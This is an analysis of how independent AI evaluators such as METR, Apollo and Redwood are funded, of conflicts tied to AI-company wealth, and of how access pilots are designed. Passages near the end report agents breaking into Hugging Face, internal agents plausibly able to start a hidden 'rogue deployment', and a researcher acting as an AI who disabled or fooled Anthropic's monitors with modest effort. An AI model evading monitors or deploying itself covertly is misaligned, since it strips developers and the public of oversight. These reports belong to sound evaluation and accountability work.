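METR's first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, or roughly two years of its spending at the time. METR would use the money to develop tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run them, a purpose broad enough to cover much of its work. But the Audacious Project supports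 a new group of recipients each year, so METR could not plan on a second grant of the same size.

The Audacious donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who are outside the small group of funders that provides most AI safety money. One reader of METR's appeal concluded that if METR can raise money from such donors, small donors who care about AI safety might do more good by giving to groups that cannot.

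METR now has many other supporters. Its website lists foundations such as Packard, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, Sijbrandij and Astralis, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving. Small gifts are the most flexible, because those made through METR's recommended donation platform are unrestricted, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Raising money from many donors takes more work, however, because an organisation has to persuade each of them, often every year.

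Some of METR's money comes through intermediaries, including funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden, and some comes from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A pooled fund saves METR from approaching each donor separately, but a single grantmaker who loses confidence in METR can redirect many donors' money at once.

Two public bodies also pay METR, and each makes it dependent in a different way. The UK AI Security Institute is a donor and partner that also tests the same companies' models, so METR might one day need to say that its own donor had got something wrong. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Losing this contract would do little financial damage, because it provides only a small part of METR's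 income. But METR would not be well placed to judge any methods it had helped the office choose.

METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the most advanced developers. In November 2025 it said it could make excellent use of about $15 million in 2026, split equally among its three main areas of work. By August 2026, despite its restrictions on donors, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Spread over three years, that would be nearly $24 million a year, almost three times what it spent in 2024. The money is for new tests, incident investigations and company risk assessments. METR has already used donors' support to hire an experienced chief operating officer and make some contractors full-time staff.

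### Four other ways to finance an evaluator

Apollo Research began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and a funding gap of $1.4 million for its first year. It had no charity of its own, so Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on its behalf. In January 2026 Apollo left that arrangement and became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but also commits to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand was growing and that it expected a nonprofit would struggle to serve the market for evaluations at scale.

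The new company raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build software that monitors AI coding agents. It also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so the investors did not get donor-funded work for free. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

Apollo's view of company money is nearly the opposite of METR's. It generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should be properly compensated. Its published rules forbid payment that depends on the result, and they forbid Apollo from accepting grants or investment outside the evaluation contract from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, but the monitoring software creates another,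 because Apollo is offering it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include the companies whose models it tests. The published rules do not mention product sales.

Apollo has reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the company's mission first. One is among the three current seats, and the second will be added if the board grows to six. The other directors would outnumber them in either case.

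Transluce has remained a nonprofit but wants to earn more. When it sought $11 million for a year, it was earning about 20% of its funding and hoped to build that revenue into a sustainable business. Donors would then subsidise public-interest work that customers would not buy. Its software for analysing agents' behaviour already had users at more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo and Redwood. Transluce also works as a contractor for the European AI Office. It gave no breakdown of its earnings by customer, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI companies contribute. Transluce's *Our Purpose* names Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its philanthropic supporters.

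AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that aims to make outside audits of advanced AI effective and universal. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditor itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, named Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and Fathom among its funders and said that no donor provides a majority of its funding. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff.

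Unlike METR, AVERI accepts gifts from non-executive employees of AI companies. It has also taken money from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that would probably gain if audits became common. That is a milder conflict of interest than taking money from a developer, but it could still influence which kinds of audit AVERI promotes.

Redwood Research is the fourth, and the table sets all of them beside METR.

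| Organisation and legal form | Main funders | Income from AI companies | In-kind support | Conflict rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, nonprofit | Audacious Project, foundations, individuals, pooled funds, UK AI Security Institute | None | Free tokens and model access | No company money or gifts from frontier AI companies' staff; reports disclose remaining conflicts | METR |
| Apollo Research, public benefit corporation since 2026 | Venture investors, some philanthropy | Asks for market-rate fees | – | No pay that depends on results; no outside grants or investment from companies it evaluates | Apollo Research |
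| Transluce, nonprofit | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and others | Earns about 20% of its funding, with no breakdown by customer | Access to OpenAI's o3 model before release | Helped create AEF-1, a minimum standard for evaluators | Transluce |
| AVERI, nonprofit | Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, individuals and others | No cash from frontier developers | Five companies have offered usage credits | No donor provides a majority | Brundage; TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) |
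| Redwood Research, nonprofit | Coefficient Giving | At most $22,100 in 2024, its entire income that year | Access to OpenAI's internal monitoring for a three-week test | – | ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*; METR |

A cap on company income is a compromise between refusing such income, as METR does, and charging companies fees, as Apollo does. FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers, including charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its yearly revenue. An evaluator with that cap could lose every corporate client and keep most of its staff. FAR.AI also said in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges such companies market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them. Free evaluations can fairly be criticised as a subsidy. When METR reviews a developer's risk report, donors pay for work that the developer could easily afford and may well find useful. METR's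 donors are in effect buying the assurance that the developer was not a paying client.

The conflict rules also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Cooling-off periods would be expensive for organisations that need to hire from the industry, and a funder that wants them should expect to cover the cost. METR's economist Tom Cunningham, for instance, came from OpenAI. If he had had to wait a year before working on anything that concerned OpenAI, METR would have had to find him other work or hire somebody with less recent knowledge.

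### When one funder supplies most of the budget

Redwood's accounts show how unevenly funding can arrive. Its income was $10.0 million in 2023, and Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group* lists grants of $3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and $598,000 from Founders Pledge. In 2024 its income was only $22,100, and it covered its spending of $2.92 million with money raised earlier. It ended the year with assets of $6.56 million, enough for more than two further years at that rate of spending.

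Coefficient Giving's newest support for Redwood is more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year, about 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. Coefficient had previously given Redwood $9.42 million in general support under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' money comes from the same couple who provide most of Coefficient's, so Redwood has had fewer independent backers than a list of its grants suggests.

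Having a single large funder has advantages. Redwood's managers can spend less time on fundraising, and Coefficient can fund, with one decision, a team that might otherwise take years to assemble. When OpenAI needed outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood already had people who could do the work.

Losing a large grant is dangerous when the organisation has expanded its spending to match it. If Redwood hires enough staff to spend $35 million a year and Coefficient then withdraws, it will need a sum equal to more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its recipients in its main 2026 round. Few other funders could provide that much, and those that could may have no relationship with Redwood because they assumed for years that it did not need them.

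Reserves provide much less protection when an organisation depends on one funder for most of its budget. In 2024, METR spent $8.2 million and had $5.4 million in net assets. If it lost a funder that supplied half its budget, those reserves would cover the shortfall for about 16 months. If that funder had supplied 90%, they would last less than nine months.

The funder's influence may be harder to notice than its departure. Even without instructions from Coefficient to avoid a subject, Redwood's staff might never propose a project that they think would annoy or bore Coefficient, which pays for nearly everything. Having several funders makes this less likely because a project that one dislikes may appeal to another. AVERI's statement that no donor supplies a majority of its funding is therefore more informative than a long list of donors, which may include one who gives nearly all the money.

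But some evaluators share funders. Schmidt Sciences supports METR, Transluce and FAR.AI. Halcyon Futures supports both Transluce and AVERI, and the investor Geoff Ralston gives to both METR and AVERI. If one of these funders turned to other causes, two or three evaluators could lose money in the same year and all ask the remaining funders for more.

### Why core support suits this work

Project grants work best when the work can be specified in advance, which evaluators often can't do. In early July 2026 nobody could have applied for a grant to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and a normal application afterwards would have taken too long. An evaluator with core support can move staff to such an incident within days, while one funded by project grants has to ask each funder for permission or hope that the incident fits work it has already promised to do.

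Hiring is another reason. A researcher with an offer of a permanent job at an AI company has little incentive to accept a post that ends with a one-year grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that the new commitments would let FAR.AI offer competitive, long-term positions and cope with changes in the funding environment. Project funding may also exclude costs that belong to no single project, such as security or the upkeep of an old test that newer models have begun to pass.

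Core support also gives an evaluator more control over what it tests. If a funder pays only for work on biological weapons risks, the evaluator has to spend the money on that, even if its staff have become more worried about something else. With unrestricted money, the evaluator can change its priorities as the evidence changes, or drop a test that is no longer informative. That freedom is part of its independence, and a funder can restrict it as easily as a developer can.

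These arguments mostly come from organisations that want core support and have obvious reasons to prefer money without conditions. Funders reasonably worry that a large multi-year grant can keep a mediocre evaluator in business long after better ones have appeared, and that they may learn of the problem only when the grant comes up for renewal. They can reduce that risk by paying in yearly instalments and asking for regular reports, as long as they do not renegotiate the whole programme each time. Coefficient seems to fund Epoch in a similar way. Epoch's $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 is almost exactly a third of its $68 million, three-year renewal from Coefficient, so it is presumably the first year's payment.

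Project grants are still useful. Coefficient also gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 for a mathematics benchmark. A small grant with a clear product is a sensible way to try out a new group or an untested method. Such grants work poorly when an evaluator has to fund its permanent staff from a dozen of them, each with its own deadline and report. Two or three years of core support from several funders, with project grants on top, would suit most of the organisations described here.

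### Does free access compromise an evaluator?

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. A sceptic could reasonably say that free tokens amount to funding. If METR would otherwise have bought $1 million of tokens in a year, the free tokens save it $1 million, which it can spend on salaries. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and several companies have supplied free access even when METR was not evaluating their models. In its appeal to donors, METR gave this access as an example of the conflicting incentives to which it was "definitely not immune".

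AVERI has a similar arrangement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits, and TBPN Digest reported that AVERI takes credits but no cash from frontier developers. Credits don't cover salaries or rent, so losing them would not close the organisation as losing its main client would. But they are still worth money, and a company can withdraw them at any time.

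For models that are already on sale, donors could solve the problem by buying the tokens. Epoch's $600,000 grant for computing gives some idea of the cost, though a group that tests agents intensively might need several times as much. METR, which has raised $71 million, could afford even $2 million a year. But charitable money would then go to some of the richest companies in the world. An evaluator that prefers to keep the free tokens could at least publish what each developer's tokens would have cost, so that readers could judge how much it depends on those companies.

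Unreleased models and internal records are different because no donor can buy them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from public products. Giving an evaluator the access needed for the evaluation itself seems more like letting an inspector into a factory than paying the inspector.

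Most AI developers do not have to admit evaluators, whereas a factory's owner usually has to admit an inspector. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This control over access could compromise an evaluator more than a fee would, because a donation can replace a lost fee but not lost access.

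The terms of access matter more than its price. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the four participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, and calls this a meaningful improvement. It also warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR has been similarly modest about its other work, and once clarified that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

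Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the funding of independent assessors as "brittle and unsustainable", and warns that small ones can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Donations can protect them from this dependence, and also strengthen their position when they negotiate over access. A group with two years of salaries in the bank can reject a contract that gives the developer a veto and test the public version of the model instead, which is much harder for a group that needs the contract to justify its next grant.

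## What happens when donors' money comes from AI companies?

Donations do less to keep evaluators independent of AI companies when the donors' wealth consists of shares in those companies. This wealth became much easier to turn into grants on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares sold for $83 in the offering and closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

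### What the donors have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Stockholders must approve the transfer, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline (Anthropic, 2026, *Investing in the public benefit*). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise and the extra 2% would take the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

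Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so a grant from it would be company money. METR refuses such money and Apollo does not take grants from companies it evaluates, so neither would accept one. Anthropic has said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or respond to AI's effects on jobs. It keeps its own safety research inside the company and did not mention outside evaluation.

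Employees may matter more to evaluators. About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly hold a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Anthropic matches their gifts of shares, and roughly half take part. For early hires, the company gave three shares for every one they donated (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Shareholders bear the cost of the matching, which Anthropic included among non-cash expenses in figures it showed to prospective investors (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

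Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together amount to roughly 20% of its shares (Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026)). Those shares are worth $300 billion at the listing valuation, but most of the money will take time to reach any charity. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a filing that let staff, former staff and some others sell up to a tenth of their restricted shares from the first day of trading, with further releases over the following 11 weeks, all subject to conditions.

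The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion, and it appoints OpenAI's board. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, puts the stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025. It also reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about $41 million paid in all of 2025. These figures are unconfirmed, but they fit the pace of the foundation's announcements.

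Few of those announcements concern governance. AI Resilience, one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes, supports technical ways of reducing AI's risks. It is the most likely source of money for evaluators, but the foundation had not published its AI safety grants by November. The foundation's health programme has announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, in *Public Data for Health*). A $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services, which will increase the number of systems that need checking, but it does not fund that work.

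### How much might arrive each year

Two projections of new American giving circulate widely. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. 80,000 Hours reports her full range as $37 billion to $100 billion, which covers giving by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation once Anthropic and OpenAI are both public. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan notes that Berger's figure comes from a model and also depends on both companies going public. Anthropic has now completed its listing.

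Both numbers depend on donors giving quickly. Anthropic's $300 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion add up to $430 billion, so $37 billion a year would be about 8.6% of the total. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be $21.5 billion here. Donor-advised funds and a company-owned fund like Anthropic's have no such minimum. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency. The projections also depend on share prices holding up for years.

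Most of the money will go to other causes. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it, and at least one Anthropic founder intends to give to a children's savings programme. But even 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, about 45 times what METR spent in 2024, so even an evaluator with modest hopes could reasonably start planning for it.

### Donors who gain when the company does well

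Suppose a donor owns $2 billion of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $10 million. If the evaluator finds a serious flaw and the share price drops by 1%, the donor loses $20 million, twice the size of the grant. The donor could protect that investment without interfering with the report, simply by favouring evaluators who study other companies or subjects that rarely affect share prices.

Company founders have voting power as well as a financial interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the seven founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. Giving away ordinary shares would not by itself reduce that vote. A separate trust limits the founders' power by electing most of the board, but founders who donated would still help to run the company being assessed. The OpenAI Foundation's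 position is more awkward because it appoints OpenAI's whole board. If it paid for an evaluation of OpenAI, the arrangement would be close to the auditee-pays model, with a charity as intermediary.

Donors' investments could also bias evaluators towards harshness, so checking only for leniency is not enough. A donor whose shares are all in Anthropic might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, so it presumably did not consider this connection disqualifying.

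Some donors care about more than the share price. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that Moskovitz has repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control. He might welcome a critical report on a company that made him money. But readers of the report cannot know that, and an evaluator cannot ask them to trust a donor's character.

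### The fear of losing the next gift

The unspoken influence a large funder has over its grantees can begin before a donor gives anything. For example, a small evaluator might be finishing a report on Anthropic in January 2027 and hoping to ask 50 Anthropic employees for money in the spring. Its director might change "dangerous" to "concerning", or delay the report until summer. A researcher might propose studying another company's model. Outsiders would not notice these choices, and could not detect the influence from the evaluator's list of donors, because the employees would not have given yet.

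Nonprofits are thinking about donors whose money comes from AI companies. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built a supply chain for mobile phones so that it can grow quickly if money arrives. The head of Wild Animal Initiative has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. Neither charity assesses Anthropic, so neither has to worry about offending such donors with its findings.

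It is unclear how much this fear affects evaluators. Some employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they may prefer to fund its toughest critics. An evaluator could lose their support by being too gentle. But if an evaluator's managers don't know what prospective donors want, they are likely to be cautious, especially when salaries depend on the donations.

### When AI shares fall

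A fall in share prices would hurt an evaluator even if every donor were scrupulous. An evaluator with a yearly budget of $20 million might get $14 million of it from AI-derived wealth. If that giving falls by 80%, the evaluator loses $11.2 million a year and has $8.8 million left. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for about 21 months. The table varies the evaluator's dependence on AI-derived wealth and the size of the fall, and keeps the reserve at $20 million.

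| AI-derived part of the budget | If that giving falls by 50% | If that giving falls by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $6m | Loses $3m a year; reserve lasts 80 months | Loses $4.8m a year; reserve lasts 50 months |
| $14m | Loses $7m a year; reserve lasts 34 months | Loses $11.2m a year; reserve lasts 21 months |
| $18m | Loses $9m a year; reserve lasts 27 months | Loses $14.4m a year; reserve lasts 17 months |

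A fall of 80% is severe but plausible. The Nasdaq Composite index lost nearly that much between 2000 and 2002, and some companies lost more. Donors can soften the effect by giving a larger share of what remains, or by honouring grants they have already promised. They may instead stop giving until prices recover.

Having many donors offers little protection here. If the example evaluator received its $14 million from seven people who had never met, at $2 million each, and all seven held AI shares, it could lose most of the money in the same quarter. The head of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they will do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The lesson came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer of the movement who went to prison for fraud, but it does not help much against a risk that many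 funders share.

Holding shares in different AI companies may not protect donors much either. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC all bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If it could not pay, its suppliers would lose a customer and part of an investment, and donors with Nvidia shares would lose money along with those who held Anthropic's.

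A fall in AI share prices can also shrink the evaluator's reserve. When an employee donates shares, the recipient decides when to sell them. If the evaluator in the example kept its whole $20 million reserve in donated AI shares, an 80% fall would reduce it to $4 million, enough to cover the gap for about four months. Selling the shares on arrival avoids this risk and removes the evaluator's own financial interest in the company, so it has little reason to keep them.

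The investor Jack Selby warned in the EconoTimes article that lifting restrictions on share sales by employees and other insiders could contribute to a wider market correction. Some funders are meanwhile committing more money because they expect more to come. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, it cited "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveWell's work is unrelated to AI, but an AI evaluation organisation that hired on the same expectation would have to make deeper cuts if the money did not arrive.

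A crash would lower some costs for outside evaluators, because AI companies would probably hire fewer researchers and pay them less, and computing might become cheaper. But hospitals and banks would go on using the systems they had already bought, and developers short of cash might cut their own safety teams first. Outside evaluators could therefore be most useful when they had the least money.

### What the safeguards can do

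METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, and money in such a fund legally belongs to the charity that runs it. A ban on only employees' own gifts would therefore be easy to evade. METR's ban is most effective at removing the fear of losing future gifts, since its staff have no reason to please employees who are not allowed to give.

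Enforcing the ban depends on knowing who is giving. Donor-advised funds generally let people give anonymously, so METR would need the platform to confirm that a gift did not come from a frontier company's employee. The ban is even harder to apply to pooled funds. If an Anthropic employee gives to a general AI safety fund and its manager later chooses METR, it is not obvious that the employee directed the gift. As worded, the ban also leaves out investors who never worked for an AI company, including some of the field's largest donors. Jaan Tallinn, the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

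Critics have noticed these indirect links. In a post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR depends financially on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and called for a Congressional investigation. His claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is greatly exaggerated. METR takes no company money, and its published list of supporters, which ends with "many others", includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. But METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz now helps to finance. A careful critic could make a weaker charge, which METR could answer only by tracing money through several intermediaries.

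Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to deal with their own conflict of interest. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not personally profit from it. That removes the most obvious objection, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, unless it sells the shares. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds them, so outsiders cannot check whether it also pays evaluators. Naming it would do the couple little harm and would make the transfer a much better safeguard.

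Intermediaries put some distance between a donor and an evaluator. An Anthropic employee who gives to a pooled fund does not choose the recipients and may never read their reports. But the fund's manager does read them, and wants the employee to give again next year. A manager who thinks a harsh report on Anthropic would upset donors has the same fear of losing funding that a directly funded evaluator would have, and has influence over several evaluators at once. A manager whose donors have already committed five years of funding has less to worry about.

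An endowment gives an evaluator more protection because the donor cannot take it back. If an evaluator spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $500 million to support a $20 million budget indefinitely. That is enormous for an organisation of this size, but it is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The evaluator would have to sell the donated shares, preferably while prices were high, and spread the money across other investments. However, an endowed evaluator could become complacent, and funders could do little about it. Enough money for ten years, about $200 million before any investment returns, would give similar protection while still requiring the evaluator to show that it deserved further funding.

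Disclosure is an easier option, and METR already promises it in its reports on companies. A useful disclosure would say how much of the evaluator's income came from wealth tied to the company it assessed, since readers can do little with a list of names alone. OpenAI has introduced rules for embedded assessors, the outside evaluators to whom it gives access similar to an employee's. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Such rules usually deal with a person's own shares and past employers, but an evaluator's donors deserve the same attention.

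Recusal works well for individual staff with a conflict of interest, as at Apollo. Applying it to whole organisations would shrink an already small pool of specialised evaluators. If every organisation that had received money from Anthropic employees withdrew from assessing Anthropic, there might be no qualified group left to assess it on some subjects.

### Refuse the money or set conditions?

The case for refusing such gifts is that they could damage an evaluator's reputation. An evaluator's findings are only useful if people who dislike them still believe them, and a gift from an Anthropic employee gives those people an easy reason not to. They could dismiss a report that clears Anthropic as bought, or one that condemns OpenAI as help for a competitor. The political climate makes this worse. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, with which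 Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties. METR's recent fundraising also shows that an evaluator can refuse such gifts and still fund its work.

METR, however, can attract an unusually wide range of other donors. A new group with five staff may not have that option, and may never grow if it refuses the largest source of new money in the field. Refusal can also make a group more dependent on its remaining donors. A group that turned down donations from 40 Anthropic employees and then relied on a single grant from Coefficient would have replaced many small conflicts of interest with one large one, and Coefficient's founders also have a history with Anthropic.

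Evaluators can no longer expect their funding to be entirely free of ties to AI companies. Now that Anthropic trades publicly, almost any foundation with a broad portfolio of American shares will probably own some of it, directly or through an index fund. A foundation with 1% of its assets in AI companies has much less reason to care about one report than an employee with 95% of her savings in a single company. Evaluators therefore need a threshold for deciding which donors have a conflict of interest. An evaluator could, for example, set it at a tenth of a donor's wealth depending on a company the evaluator assesses, although it would have to rely on donors to report this honestly.

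Evaluators that publish findings about named companies should probably refuse gifts from those companies' founders, employees and corporate funds. Accepting them would make every report less credible, including those on companies with no connection to the gift. The case for accepting such gifts is much stronger for other parts of the infrastructure, such as training, shared test methods and computing power for university researchers. Sensible conditions for these gifts would be that the recipient sells any shares at once, the donor commits several years of funding in advance and has no say in what the recipient publishes, and no single company's shareholders supply more than, say, a quarter of the budget.

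Funders could make this division easier by swapping responsibilities. A foundation that has no large AI holdings and currently pays for both training and evaluation could hand the training to Anthropic's employees and spend the money it saves on evaluators. The employees' donations would then increase funding for scrutiny without going to anyone who assesses their employer. But if AI shares crashed, the training programmes would run short of money and ask the same foundation for support. The foundation could protect the evaluators' funding only if it refused, or if it had set aside some of the money it saved while AI shares were high.

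## What can a pilot programme achieve, and what must follow it?

An evaluator with no financial ties to AI companies still has to persuade them to give it access. Much of the deeper access that outsiders gained in 2026 came through pilot programmes, which are time-limited trials to learn whether an arrangement should become permanent. A pilot of outside evaluation should show whether evaluators can learn things they couldn't learn from public products, what the work costs, and who could run and pay for it afterwards.

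Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to catch misbehaving AI agents. METR told its donors that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Outsiders could not have learned this from a public product, so the visit was good evidence that access is useful. But we can learn little from one person's three-week visit about the cost of doing such work every year at every large developer, or about who would pay.

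### What to settle before a pilot starts

A pilot needs a question that could have a disappointing answer. Nearly any competent team will find something useful inside an AI company, so a pilot that tests only whether outsiders can help is bound to succeed. Testing whether six outsiders can check a developer's main safety claims within a year and publish the evidence would be more informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four precise questions about OpenAI's models, including whether training encourages them to subvert their developers' control. But answering all four might still not show whether the arrangement itself should continue.

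Comparisons are harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, where researchers could compare hundreds of industrial plants, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. A funder could instead pay two teams to study the same question, one with internal access to a company and the other using only public models and documents. If both reached the same conclusions, the internal access was probably not worth its cost.

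It would be cheaper to compare the evaluator's conclusions with the company's own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report, so Anthropic could not easily attribute the disagreement to missing information.

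The pilot's budget should include the value of donated resources, such as computing, legal advice and the hours that the company's engineers spend answering questions. Otherwise the pilot will seem cheaper than it is, and whoever takes it over will face costs they didn't expect.

The evaluator and the developer should agree on the right to publish before anyone knows the findings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its June evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Yet OpenAI had no such right over the industry-wide risk report that METR had published a month earlier. The terms seem to depend on each negotiation rather than on a settled policy.

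Finally, the sponsors need to settle what happens when the pilot ends. For example, a foundation and a government department could agree that the department will take over the funding if the company grants 80% of access requests within ten days, the evaluator can publish the evidence for its main conclusions, and the yearly cost stays below $5 million. If the pilot misses any target, its sponsors would end or redesign it.

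Without such a rule, piloting can go on indefinitely. METR says it evaluates models partly "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements", and the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes back to March 2023. METR has presumably learned a great deal since then, but nobody had promised to base a decision on what it learned.

### METR's pilots with four companies and at Anthropic

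METR's donors paid for its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot it carried out in February and March 2026 that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR produced a private report on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarised the findings across all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it.

METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas most earlier assessments had looked at one model when it went on sale. METR's most reassuring finding was that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. METR said the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state this conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects needed. However, it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

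The project showed that four competitors would accept the same assessor and a public report that none of them could veto. METR concluded that it could repeat such assessments periodically, and it lists a second exercise from August to October 2026.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

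Anthropic has compared the six to resident bank examiners. The comparison fairly describes where they sit, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

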